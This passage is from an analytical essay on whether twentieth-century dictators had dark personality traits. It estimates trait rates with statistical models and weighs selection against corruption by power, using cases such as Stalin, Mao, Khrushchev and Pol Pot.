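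Deaths were also concentrated under a few rulers. Ludwig told C-SPAN that rulers' wars and disastrous policies killed more than 200 million people during the century. If Mao was responsible for 40 million of these deaths, Hitler for 40 million (including the war in Europe), Stalin for 10 million, and the other seven for 5 million combined, the ten account for nearly half of the total. The figures for wars and famines depend heavily on how one divides the blame.

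| What counts | Approximate share belonging to the ten |
|---|---|
| Each dictator equally | 2% |
| Years in power | 5% |
| People living under dictators in 1950 | 67% |
| People living under dictators in 1980 | 2% |
| Deaths from rulers' wars and policies | Nearly 50% |

The figure for deaths is partly circular, because these men became famous for the deaths and people study the personalities of famous men. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge in a footnote that historians and journalists may see more malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. Because the figure is weighted by deaths, it shows who presided over the killing rather than how many dictators had dark traits.

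### Less cruel autocrats

The footnote suggests looking at autocrats who killed fewer people, such as António Salazar, a former economics professor who governed Portugal from 1932 to 1968. He lived frugally, disliked crowds and never built a cult on the scale of Mussolini's, so he doesn't seem to have needed much admiration. But for 36 years he apparently thought that nobody else could run the country. He may also have been callous, since his secret police tortured prisoners, more than 30 inmates died in a camp on Cape Verde, and his army fought brutal colonial wars in Africa from 1961.

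Josip Broz Tito, the ruler of Yugoslavia, seems likely to have been narcissistic and Machiavellian, but much less likely to have been psychopathic. He loved uniforms, palaces and his yacht, and every year young people carried a baton across the country for his birthday. Partisans under his command killed tens of thousands of prisoners at the end of the Second World War. After he broke with Stalin in 1948, the police sent about 13,000 suspected Stalinists to the prison island of Goli Otok, where guards made inmates beat new arrivals. He was milder in later years. He imprisoned his former comrade Milovan Djilas but let him live, and allowed his fallen security chief, Aleksandar Ranković, to retire.

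Nikita Khrushchev would probably seem more psychopathic to someone judging him by his conduct in 1937 than to someone judging him by his conduct in 1957. He helped Stalin carry out the Terror in Moscow and Ukraine, and in 1953 he led the arrest of the police chief Lavrenty Beria, who was then tried and shot. But when Molotov and others tried to depose him in 1957, he sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and put another rival in charge of a power station. Smith and colleagues mention a 1964 study of Khrushchev's personality, but that was decades before anyone proposed the dark triad.

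Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, is a borderline case of a dictator because he held regular elections. His party won every one, and he sued opponents for defamation and detained some without trial, including the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh, who was held for 23 years. Yet Lee also asked for his house to be demolished after his death, partly so that it wouldn't become a monument, which suggests he didn't crave worship. Althaus and Baumann count him among the autocrats who enacted relatively beneficial policies.

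Nobody has assessed these four men with the kind of questionnaire used for Hitler, and neither four nor ten hand-picked examples can establish a rate. The four do show that a ruler can be strongly Machiavellian or vain without killing on Stalin's scale, and they make it hard to believe that nearly every dictator was a psychopath. When a ruler leaves a beaten enemy alive for years, the simpler explanation is that he didn't want to kill him, though a clever psychopath might also spare his rivals because killing them is risky.

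### A range for each trait

A rough estimate for all dictators has to start from the general population. Suppose a trait follows a bell curve and 2% of adults are above the level that would worry a clinician. That level is about 2.05 standard deviations above the average. If dictators average one standard deviation higher than other people, the level is only 1.05 standard deviations above their average, and about 15% of them exceed it. The table gives results for other differences in average, and for population rates of 1% and 5%.

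| How far dictators average above the population | If 1% of the population has the trait | If 2% has it | If 5% has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| 1 standard deviation | 9% | 15% | 26% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 20% | 29% | 44% |
| 2 standard deviations | 37% | 48% | 64% |

The difficulty is choosing the right row. For narcissism, a difference of 1 to 2 standard deviations seems defensible. Nai and Toros's strongmen scored 0.7 to 1 standard deviations above other politicians, who are probably already more narcissistic than the public. Bias probably explains some of the measured gap, but unelected rulers may also be more extreme than elected ones. With a population rate of 2%, a difference of this size puts the share of dictators at about 15% to 50%.

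For psychopathy, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 is more reasonable, which implies that about 5% to 30% of dictators were psychopaths. The strongmen's gap was largest on this trait, but it also shrank most when Nai and Toros compared them with other right-wing candidates. Impulsive psychopaths may also be bad at keeping power. Even the best-documented dictators are ambiguous cases, so an estimate that most dictators were psychopaths would need much better evidence than is available.

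The range for Machiavellianism is also about 15% to 50%, but it is less reliable because the 2% starting point for this trait is only an assumption. The strongmen's gap was smallest for Machiavellianism, but the documentary evidence was strong for all four dictators in the earlier sections, and Tito and Khrushchev were also skilled schemers. With a lower cutoff, such as being more manipulative than 90% of adults, most dictators might well qualify.

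The middle values are 29% each for narcissism and Machiavellianism, 15% for psychopathy and 6% for sadism. Using these values, about 60% of dictators would have had at least one of the traits if the traits were unrelated, and 29% if they overlapped completely. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

The sadism estimate is the least reliable of the four. Nai and Toros didn't measure sadism, nobody knows how many ordinary people are sadists, and most of the witnesses who could have described a dictator's pleasure in cruelty never spoke freely. If dictators were no more sadistic than other people, about 2% of them were sadists. If they averaged one standard deviation higher, about 15% were. This range rests mostly on assumptions, and the true share could be higher. The range counts only dictators who enjoyed others' suffering. A large share would qualify as sadists under the broader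 criteria behind Coolidge and Segal's sadism scale.

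## Do dark traits bring people to power, or does power produce them?

Even a reliable count of the narcissists and psychopaths among dictators wouldn't show whether they had those traits before they took power. According to the selection account, ruthless people are more eager to rule and better at winning power, especially when the contest is violent. In a coup, for example, an officer who is willing to shoot his friends has an advantage over one who isn't. According to the corruption account, holding power changes an ambitious but fairly ordinary man. Nobody can punish him any more, so he has less reason to restrain himself, and his ministers stop telling him when he is wrong. He is also in more danger than before, since losing power may mean losing his life, so he has good reason to suspect the people around him.

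The two explanations differ on what a dictator was like before he took power. If dark traits helped him gain it, people who knew him at thirty should have noticed them.

A third possibility is that power lets people act on traits they already have. In a review described in Nautilus, the psychologist Melissa Williams found that the effect of power depends on a leader's personality, individualism, values and desire for power. A callous clerk may have the same character as a callous dictator but lack the power to have people shot. This makes it hard to test whether power makes rulers cruel, because a ruler who becomes crueller in office may have changed or may only have gained the opportunity.

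### Who becomes a leader?

Most research on whether dark traits bring people to power has studied offices and student groups, where the contests are peaceful. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) drew on 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. The correlation held for men but hardly at all for women. Leaders with these tendencies were also slightly less effective. In a summary for general readers, Landay and Harms add that employees intensely disliked such bosses, though moderate boldness may help a leader make hard decisions.

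A more recent meta-analysis suggests why the link is so weak. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people with more psychopathic traits perform worse and behave more destructively at work. An employer who promotes people for good work should therefore tend to pass them over. A militia leader choosing a deputy may care less about good work than about whether the man will carry out a massacre.

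Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, combined 18 samples totaling 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.12 between narcissism and emerging as a leader, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correcting for measurement error raised it to 0.16. Twelve of the samples were undergraduates, and many of the studies used group discussions that began without a leader.

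The correlation was 0.18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known him longer, although the margins of error overlap. In an earlier study by Delroy Paulhus, members of discussion groups found the narcissists among them confident and entertaining at first, but arrogant and cold after several weeks. A narcissist may therefore find it easier to win over strangers than people who know him well. Hitler's voters mostly saw him from a distance, while Stalin had to win over colleagues who had worked with him for years.

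Narcissism itself may not be what helps. Narcissists tend to be outgoing, and outgoing people tend to become leaders. The corrected correlation is 0.55 between narcissism and extraversion, and 0.33 between extraversion and becoming a leader. If narcissists became leaders only because they were outgoing, we would expect a correlation between narcissism and leadership of

0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18

which is slightly more than the actual 0.16. Vanity and entitlement therefore seem to give no extra advantage. A contest that rewards extraversion will still produce more narcissistic winners, even if nobody likes their narcissism.

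Grijalva and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between narcissism and how effective other people thought a leader was. The correlation with leaders' ratings of their own effectiveness was 0.29.

American presidents are a closer comparison to dictators than students are. *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Smith and colleagues, 2013) used the expert ratings described earlier to compare 42 presidents, up to George W. Bush, with the general public. It distinguished grandiose narcissism, which is flamboyant and domineering, from vulnerable narcissism, which is fragile and withdrawn. The presidents averaged 0.78 standard deviations above the population norm for grandiose narcissism, but only 0.01 above it for vulnerable narcissism. Lyndon Johnson scored highest for grandiose narcissism and Millard Fillmore lowest. Presidents with higher grandiose narcissism scores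 were more likely to have won the popular vote, but no more likely to be re-elected.

The ratings cover the years before each president took office, so the high scores are better evidence that dark traits bring people to power than that power produces them. However, hindsight may have inflated the scores. The norms also come from late twentieth-century adults, who are a questionable comparison group for a nineteenth-century president such as Andrew Jackson.

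### A contest with one winner in a million

Even a weak correlation between a dark trait and success in gaining supreme power can matter a great deal, because almost everyone fails to gain it. Suppose every person in a country has one score for the trait and another for success in the contest for power. The success score includes everything that helps a person win, such as ambition, talent, connections and luck. Suppose also that the two scores have a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, so each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is linear.

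If one person in a million wins, winners are at least 4.75 standard deviations above the population average for success, and their mean is about 4.95. A person's expected trait score is their success score multiplied by r, the correlation between the trait and success. If r is 0.3, the average winner's trait score is therefore 0.3 × 4.95, or about 1.5 standard deviations above the population average.

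Winners still differ from one another, because most of what makes them successful has nothing to do with the trait. Their trait scores have a standard deviation of roughly √(1 − r²), which is 0.95 when r is 0.3. The top 2% of the population, the "high" group, starts at 2.05 standard deviations above average. That is 0.57 above the average winner, or about 0.6 of the winners' own standard deviation, and about 28% of a bell curve is beyond that point. In general,

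share of winners who are high ≈ 1 − Φ((2.05 − 4.95r) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a less selective contest.

| Correlation r between trait and success | Average trait score of one-in-a-million winners | Share high if one in a million wins | Share high if one in a thousand wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
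| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6% | 4% |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 28% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 69% | 34% |

A correlation of 0.1 between a dark trait and winning power would be almost impossible to notice in everyday life, but it triples the share of winners who have the trait. At a correlation of 0.5, more than two thirds of winners have it, even if power changes nobody's personality.

Nobody has measured r for the contests that produce dictators, so we don't know which row of the table is right. The presidents provide a rough guide. If a president is one person in a million, an average of 0.78 standard deviations above the norm implies an r of 0.78 / 4.95, or 0.16. This matches the corrected figure for narcissism in the leadership studies, but the two methods are so different that the match may be luck. At that value, 10% of winners would be highly narcissistic.

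The correlation could well be higher for dictators. An American candidate who had his rivals killed would probably lose the election and go to prison, while in many dictatorships people gain power this way. But the correlation could also be lower. Officers sometimes choose the most senior general because he offends nobody, and Kim Il-sung owed his position largely to the Soviet army. The correlation can also change over time within one country. Watts and colleagues found that presidents became more grandiose over the centuries, and suggest that heavier media coverage may have rewarded flamboyance. A correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for psychopathy would match the difference of 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations assumed earlier for dictators.

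The model also assumes that more of a trait always helps. If extremely impulsive psychopaths tend to be shot or imprisoned early, the winners will include fewer of them than the table implies. Every winner in the model is also an extreme case, and bell curves are least reliable at the extremes.

### Giving people power at random

To test the corruption account properly, researchers need to give power to people who haven't sought it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with students at a Swiss business school in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 leaders, who each divided real money between themselves and one or three followers in the same room. The followers had no say. Leaders could leave the money as it was, share it more equally, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could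 also take an extra 150 points, which cost the followers 180.

| Leader's power | Predicted chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders played 15 rounds for money. Before anyone knew who would lead, the experimenters asked all the participants what a responsible leader should do, and 3% chose the selfish option. After the fifth round, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and after the tenth they also got the more lucrative selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 19% of those with extra power made no selfish choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of the others.

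Students who scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved less selfishly at first, but extra power still made them more selfish. The effect was stronger in leaders with high testosterone.

Because Bendahan and colleagues assigned power at random, selection can't explain these differences. But the leaders may have responded to different temptations without changing as people. When a leader had three followers, the followers shared the loss of 60 points, so each lost only 20, which may have been easier on the leader's conscience. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish. Real power also brings bigger temptations and more distant victims, so the experiment is fairly realistic in this respect. It shows that power can quickly make people act worse, but not that power makes them callous.

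The game also leaves out most of the conditions in the corruption account of dictators. It removes a restraint, but no flatterers misinform the leader and nobody is plotting to kill him. The worst he can do is cost a fellow student a few dollars, and he goes back to being an ordinary student when the game ends. Someone who takes the extra money might still be horrified by an order to shoot a prisoner. We can learn from a game like this which way power pushes people, but not how far twenty years of absolute rule would push them.

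Mead (2018) tested whether power increases narcissism, and expected the largest effect on entitlement and exploitation in people with high testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports that the results fit that prediction. This is closer to evidence of a change in personality than a choice about money is, although people who feel entitled just after receiving power may not feel that way a month later. A related experiment, described in CEIBS's *Does power corrupt the mind?*, found suggestive evidence that leaders with more followers use less principled moral reasoning, and that this makes them more selfish.

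High office can have good effects as well as bad. Cislak and three colleagues (2018) distinguished power over other people from personal control, or control over one's own life. In three studies in Poland and the United States, power over others was associated with more aggression and exploitation, and personal control with less of both, according to the University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018). A high position usually brings both, so its overall effect depends on which is stronger.

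The last of these studies surveyed 557 employees at different levels of their organisations. It can't rule out selection, because aggressive people may seek jobs that let them order others about. If the distinction between power over others and control over one's own life holds for rulers, dictators are in a particularly bad position, because they have almost unlimited power over others but lack secure control over their own lives if they fear a coup.

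### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, believes that long periods in power can cause a personality disorder. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed "hubris syndrome" after studying a century of American presidents and British prime ministers. They listed 14 symptoms, nine of which, such as contempt for advice, overlap with established personality disorders. The other five include identifying oneself with the nation, using the royal "we", and acting recklessly. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including at least one of those five.

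Hubris syndrome appears only after someone has held power for some time, whereas ordinary personality disorders begin by early adulthood. In an interview with The Conversation, Owen said that everyone involved with Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair noticed a change in them after several years in office. Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, said that the syndrome tends to fade as the person loses power, but he and Davidson didn't know exactly how it was related to narcissistic personality disorder.

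The psychiatrist Jean-Paul Selten proposes a stricter definition of hubris syndrome in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems* (2023). He would require grandiosity together with irresponsibility, impulsivity, recklessness or a lack of planning, and these traits must all have appeared or become much worse after the person gained power. He admits that the syndrome is difficult to separate from narcissistic personality disorder, and that leaders who have it won't agree to an examination. He therefore suggests following successful young politicians over time, which would be a much better test than asking colleagues afterwards whether a prime minister had changed.

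Selten thinks most people who develop the syndrome functioned well beforehand, because exaggerated pride and contempt for others make it hard to win elections. The ratings of presidents cast some doubt on this, since the more grandiose candidates did better in the popular vote. Owen expects the syndrome to fade after a leader leaves office, but Selten cites anecdotal evidence that the lack of self-criticism often persists.

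Several of the symptoms can hardly appear in someone without power. A junior politician is in no position to make reckless decisions for a country, and he would seem ridiculous if he treated the nation's interests as identical with his own. Friends may therefore notice new behaviour in a leader whose personality has not changed. If the symptoms faded after he left office, that would be just as ambiguous, because a retired prime minister has fewer chances to ignore his advisers.

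### Glad's combined account

In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, Betty Glad (2002) argued that the same traits could help a man win power and then ruin his judgement. She used ancient tyrants and three modern ones to compare several explanations for why so many tyrants undermine themselves after they have won, and concluded that narcissism combined with a very weak conscience fit best.

Such a man has advantages while he is rising to power. He makes large promises without embarrassment, betrays allies when it suits him, and suspects plots when people may really be plotting against him. Rivals and superiors also limit what he can do, so he has to keep his fantasies in check. Once he has consolidated power, nothing forces him to compare his ideas with reality, and he begins to act on his fantasies. His plans fail more often, he blames enemies for the failures, and he becomes more paranoid. Glad believes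 that how his career ends depends on his political and social situation.

This account explains some puzzling decisions better than simple ruthlessness does. Machiavelli advised a new ruler to commit all necessary cruelties at once and then stop, so that people would feel safe again. Stalin did nearly the opposite, carrying out his worst purge about eight years after he beat his main rivals. In 1941 he also dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade.

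A ruler with an ordinary personality might make similar mistakes if people were afraid to tell him the truth. Mao's officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and even a modest man would have made bad decisions with those figures. We can tell the two explanations apart by looking at how a ruler responds to accurate information. If he has merely been misinformed, he should change course. Mao received Peng Dehuai's letter and punished him for it, which supports Glad's explanation. Stalin's case is less clear, because some of the reports he received in 1941 were contradictory and he suspected that Britain wanted to draw him into the war.

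Glad's theory is weaker at explaining how tyrants fall. Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung all held power until they died, at 74, 82 and 82. Of the four dictators examined in detail here, only Hitler clearly destroyed himself by overreaching. A ruler's dark traits may damage his country for decades without causing him to lose power.

### Did ruling make Stalin?

In the first volume of his biography of Stalin (2014), Stephen Kotkin makes a strong case that power corrupted Stalin. He argues that building and running a dictatorship formed Stalin's character, and rejects the idea that a violent childhood made him a tyrant. One of his examples is the document known as Lenin's Testament, which called Stalin too rude and proposed removing him as the party's general secretary. Stalin's enemies used it against him for years, and Kotkin thinks it left him with a deep sense of grievance.

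Kotkin's best evidence is how Stalin's colleagues treated him. They saw him constantly in the mid-1920s, when they could still remove him, and they kept him on even though he offered to resign several times. If he had already been an obvious psychopath, so many experienced politicians would probably have noticed.

Stalin was a skilled manipulator, though, and would have hidden the worst of himself. He was also willing to kill before he ruled the country. In 1918 the Bolsheviks sent him to Tsaritsyn to secure food supplies, and he had former tsarist officers and suspected plotters arrested and shot, often on little evidence. This counts against the idea that he was harmless until supreme power changed him. But he already had great local power in Tsaritsyn, and other Bolsheviks were shooting people in the civil war, so the shootings don't show that he was unusually cruel for a man in his position.

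Evidence about Stalin's life before the revolution would be more useful, but much of it comes from people who wrote after he had become famous. His boyhood friend Joseph Iremashvili wrote that Stalin's father had hardened him with beatings. Iremashvili published this in 1932, after the Bolsheviks had driven him out of Georgia.

The selection account probably explains Stalin's Machiavellianism better, because he defeated his rivals through manipulation and so must have been skilled at it before he won. Corruption by power more plausibly explains his suspicion, which seems to have grown worse the longer he ruled. There is too little early evidence to say which account better explains his callousness.

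Khrushchev and Brezhnev later led the same party as Stalin, and neither carried out anything like the Great Terror. Neither man had as much power as Stalin, though, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, so the comparison doesn't rule out that power made Stalin what he was. A dictator's power may have to be nearly absolute before it changes him very much.

Dictators who inherited power would make a better test, because they didn't have to win it the way founders did. Heirs should have fewer dark traits than the founders of their regimes if selection explains most of those traits, but should end up much the same after a long rule if corruption explains most of them. Jean-Claude Duvalier, who became president of Haiti at 19, killed far fewer people than his father had. Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor when his elder brother's death in a car crash made him the heir in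 Syria, and after 2011 his forces killed well over a hundred thousand people in a civil war. A comparison of heirs and founders would have to measure the traits separately from the killing, and allow for the genes and upbringing that sons get from their fathers.

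## How much of the mass killing can personality explain?

Even if a dictator clearly had dark traits before he took power, those traits may not be the reason people died under him. His party might have killed much the same people under a gentler leader. To find out, we would need to replace the ruler and keep everything else the same. A ruler's natural death sometimes comes close to this.

### When the ruler dies

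Stalin died of a stroke in March 1953. Within about a month, his successors had dropped the case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors accused of murdering Soviet leaders, announced an amnesty for some 1.2 million prisoners and forbidden the police to torture suspects. The party, its doctrine and the secret police remained. After Mao died in September 1976, his successors arrested his closest radical allies within a month, and over the next few years they cleared most of the people he had punished as Rightists. Neither country went back to killing on the old scale, although the Chinese army shot hundreds, possibly thousands, of protesters in 1989.

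Killing fell steeply under both Stalin and Mao before they died. Soviet records show about 329,000 political executions in 1938 and 2,600 in 1939, though they leave out some 22,000 Polish prisoners whom the police shot in 1940. China's famine ended in the early 1960s, and the worst violence of the Cultural Revolution ended several years before Mao died. Stalin presumably had the same character in 1939 as in 1938, so his character can't by itself explain when the killing started and stopped. Still, the Terror ended when he ordered it to, so a great deal depended on his decisions.

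Two deaths are too few to rule out coincidence. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations because a crisis may both provoke an assassination and affect the economy. A heart attack can happen whether the economy is doing well or badly, so if growth changes unusually after such deaths, the change of leader is probably the cause.

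For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Growth also fluctuates for other reasons. If a country's yearly growth has variance σ², the difference between two separate five-year averages has variance 2σ²/5. Jones and Olken therefore calculated

J = average of [(change in growth)² / (2σ²/5)]

which should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.31 for all the leaders and 1.62 for the autocrats. The second figure implies that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average adds about 2.1 percentage points to growth every year. The effect was strongest in autocracies without political parties. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, but only 22 of the leaders were democrats. As a check, they repeated the test with dates five or six years before the real deaths, and found nothing unusual.

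China is one of their most striking cases. Its economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards.

This is good evidence that individual autocrats matter, but it concerns growth rather than killing. Leaders also differ in competence and economic beliefs, not just character. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after the deaths, though such conflicts are rare enough that they could have missed a change. *Leader Value Added*, a later study of growth, points out that their growth result reveals little about any particular leader.

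### Is it the man or his power?

A dictatorship becomes more personal as one man takes control from his party or junta. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, found that this leads to more repression. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists the components of one score for personal power, which include whether the ruler controls the security forces and senior appointments, whether he has set up his own paramilitary group, and whether he has purged the military. None of the components describes his character. Because military purges are a form of repression, the score would correlate with repression to some extent in any case.

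Both the corruption account and the selection account could explain the link between personal power and repression. One way to tell them apart is to follow a single ruler as his power grows. Stalin had Trotsky deported in 1929 and murdered in 1940. By 1929 he had hated Trotsky for years, but he still had to consider what his colleagues would accept.

Jones and Olken's study of leaders' deaths provides the opposite comparison, because the ruler changes while the system mostly stays the same. Their results suggest that character matters more when power is concentrated. A committee of ten can outvote a cruel member, but a cruel man who rules alone can turn his cruelty into policy. Personal power can therefore both increase average repression and widen the differences between dictators.

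### Killing as a strategy

Many scholars explain mass killing without referring to the ruler's personality. In *Final solutions*, Valentino (2001) examined eight cases, including the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Cambodia and Guatemala. He concluded that mass killing is usually a policy that a small group of leaders adopts to achieve its most important aims or remove its most dangerous threats, and that it does not need the support of most of society. In Guatemala in the early 1980s, for example, the army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages because it believed that guerrillas got food and recruits there, a reason a general could act on without enjoying the killing.

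Valentino gives leaders the central role in mass killing, arguing mainly against theories that blame a whole society's hatreds or its system of government. Leaders' personalities could therefore matter in his account. It explains why killing might seem useful to a leader, but not why one leader would order it and another in the same position would refuse.

The genocide scholar Gregory Stanton raises a different objection in *Final Solutions*, a review of Valentino's later book, where he argues that Valentino underrates nationalism, hatred and racism. The Holocaust supports Stanton's argument. In the spring and summer of 1944, when Germany was losing the war and short of workers, the Nazis and their Hungarian allies deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of whom the SS killed on arrival at Auschwitz. This made strategic sense only to people who believed that Jews were directing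 the war against Germany.

Those who emphasise ideology argue that beliefs like this explain most of the killing. If a party is certain that it can build a perfect society, and that a particular class or race stands in the way, it may think the happiness of everyone born later justifies killing that group. Ideology also explains the choice of victims better than personality does, because a sadist has no particular reason to target peasants for owning two cows. In *61,911,000 Victims*, a history of Soviet killing, Rummel uses the phrase "Utopianism Empowered", which puts some of the blame on power as well. The archives don't support a death toll as high as the one in his title.

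Doctrine alone is not enough, however. Communist parties ruled Hungary, Poland and Cuba for decades without killing on the scale of Stalin or Mao.

War is another common factor. The Ottoman government killed the Armenians during the First World War, and the genocides of the Jews and the Rwandan Tutsi also took place in wartime. War makes it easier to hide murders and to treat civilians as traitors. But Hitler started the war in Europe, so treating it as a cause unrelated to him would understate his responsibility.

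A ruler also needs thousands of people to do the killing, and most of them don't seem to have unusual personalities. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen, many of them middle-aged men from Hamburg. Before their first massacre in Poland, in July 1942, their commander offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted at once, though others dropped out once the shooting began. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews. Dark traits are too rare to explain why so many men took part, although they might explain who gave the orders.

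### Purges against coups

Dictators often try to prevent coups by rotating their generals, setting up rival armed forces or purging officers, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. Abd al-Karim Qasim, who seized power in Iraq in 1958, spared his former deputy, Abdul Salam Arif, after a court condemned Arif to death for plotting against him. In February 1963 Arif took part in a coup, and the plotters shot Qasim. Later Iraqi rulers could conclude from this that sparing a rival was dangerous, whether or not they were psychopaths.

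Stalin's purge of the Red Army, in which three of its five marshals died, may have been partly an attempt to prevent a coup. Historians have found no good evidence of a military plot, but a dictator who waits for proof may be overthrown first. Stalin could instead have retired the officers or moved them to distant commands, as many other dictators have done. His choice to kill them may reflect his character, or a fear that retired marshals would still have friends in the army.

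Coup-proofing is a much weaker explanation for the killing of ordinary people. Most of Stalin's victims in the Great Terror commanded no troops and had no chance of overthrowing him.

### Why torture is more common with several parties

Vreeland's *Political Institutions and Human Rights* found more torture in dictatorships that allowed several parties than in those with one party or none. If torture mainly reflected the ruler's sadism, we would expect the opposite, because he faces less opposition where rival parties are banned. On a scale from 1 to 5, based on American government reports on 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996, torture averaged 3.1 in those with several parties and 2.8 in the rest. After controlling for civil war, population and other factors, Vreeland estimated that a typical dictatorship with little torture had a 14% chance of severe torture the next year if it allowed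 several parties, and 7% if it didn't.

Vreeland argues that people in a closed dictatorship know exactly what is forbidden and expect the police to catch them, so few resist and the police need to torture fewer people. Once a ruler allows some opposition, the limits become unclear, more people overstep them, and the police torture those people to get information or frighten others. Low rates of torture in a closed dictatorship may therefore show how well the threat of torture deters resistance.

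Torture often rose under the same ruler after he legalised other parties:

| Ruler | Average torture before | Average torture after |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Biya, Cameroon | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Juvénal Habyarimana, Rwanda | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Ibrahim Babangida, Nigeria | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Omar Bongo, Gabon | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Maaouya Ould Taya, Mauritania | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Legalising parties is unlikely to have made these men more sadistic, so something else must explain most of the increase. The parties may not have caused it. Rebels invaded Rwanda in October 1990, shortly before Habyarimana legalised parties, and the war probably contributed to the increase there.

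Vreeland's finding makes a country's rate of torture poor evidence of its ruler's sadism. But the gap of 0.3 points is small, so the finding doesn't show that personality is irrelevant. Whether a dictatorship allowed several parties accounts for only about 2% of the variation in torture, before any adjustment for other factors. The data also begin long after Hitler, Stalin and Mao had died. Vreeland notes that torture was widespread in Saddam Hussein's closed dictatorship, and that closed regimes may go furthest when something goes wrong. They may also hide torture better, although he argues that hiding it would defeat its purpose of intimidating people.

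Frantz and colleagues' result does not necessarily contradict Vreeland's, because personal rule differs from a ban on parties and repression includes much more than torture. A ruling party that bans all others can still restrain its leader, and a personal ruler can tolerate a few weak parties.

### Stalin and Khrushchev

Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. Khrushchev is the closer match to Stalin because he had taken part in the Terror himself and later ruled through many of the same officials. If communist doctrine were enough to cause mass killing, the killing should have continued under Khrushchev.

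Khrushchev's character isn't the only possible reason the terror didn't return under him. In 1937 Stalin expected a war with Germany or Japan, whereas twenty years later the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and a belt of allied states. Khrushchev also had less power than Stalin, and his colleagues had lived through the terror of the 1930s and knew they might be victims of a new one. He was still willing to kill when he saw a threat. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, in which about 2,500 Hungarians died, and soldiers shot more than 20 people during a strike in Novocherkassk in 1962.

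Lavrenty Beria, not Khrushchev, took the first steps away from terror. He took charge of the police again when Stalin died, proposed the amnesty, and issued the order against torture. Beria had supervised torture and mass executions for years, and there is considerable evidence that he was a serial rapist. He probably pursued these reforms to make himself popular and put the blame on Stalin.

Beria's reforms are evidence that Stalin mattered personally, since even one of his cruellest subordinates abandoned some of Stalin's methods as soon as Stalin died. They are also evidence that dark traits alone are not enough to produce terror, because Beria very probably had such traits but had more to gain in 1953 from releasing prisoners. Stalin's extreme suspicion may explain more of the difference between the two men's actions than any taste for cruelty.

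### Pol Pot

Pol Pot is a hard case for the view that leaders responsible for mass killing have obviously dark personalities. He led the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, when 1.5 to 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people died. In the 1950s, under his original name, Saloth Sar, he taught at a private school in Phnom Penh. For the biography *Brother Number One* (1992), the historian David Chandler interviewed people who had known him. They remembered a gentle, soft-spoken man and a good teacher, and found it hard to connect him with what happened later.

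Pol Pot also showed little of the usual dictator's vanity. For more than a year after taking power, his government didn't reveal that he was Saloth Sar, or even that a communist party was in charge. A personality cult was only beginning when Vietnam overthrew him. The painter Vann Nath survived S-21, the regime's main torture prison, because his captors wanted portraits of Pol Pot.

Gentle manners are weak evidence of compassion, and Pol Pot's former students had never seen him with power. His secrecy and his purges of old comrades suggest strong Machiavellianism. More than 12,000 people died after being sent to S-21 prison, many of them members of his own movement. In June 1997, long after he had lost control of the country, he ordered the killing of his former defence minister, Son Sen, and his men murdered about a dozen of Son Sen's relatives, including children. In an interview that October,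 he said his conscience was clear.

Althaus and Baumann's claim that Pol Pot had elevated dark traits is plausible for Machiavellianism and callousness, but there is much less evidence that he was sadistic. The director of S-21 reported to Pol Pot's deputies, and no well-known testimony describes Pol Pot watching torture or enjoying accounts of it.

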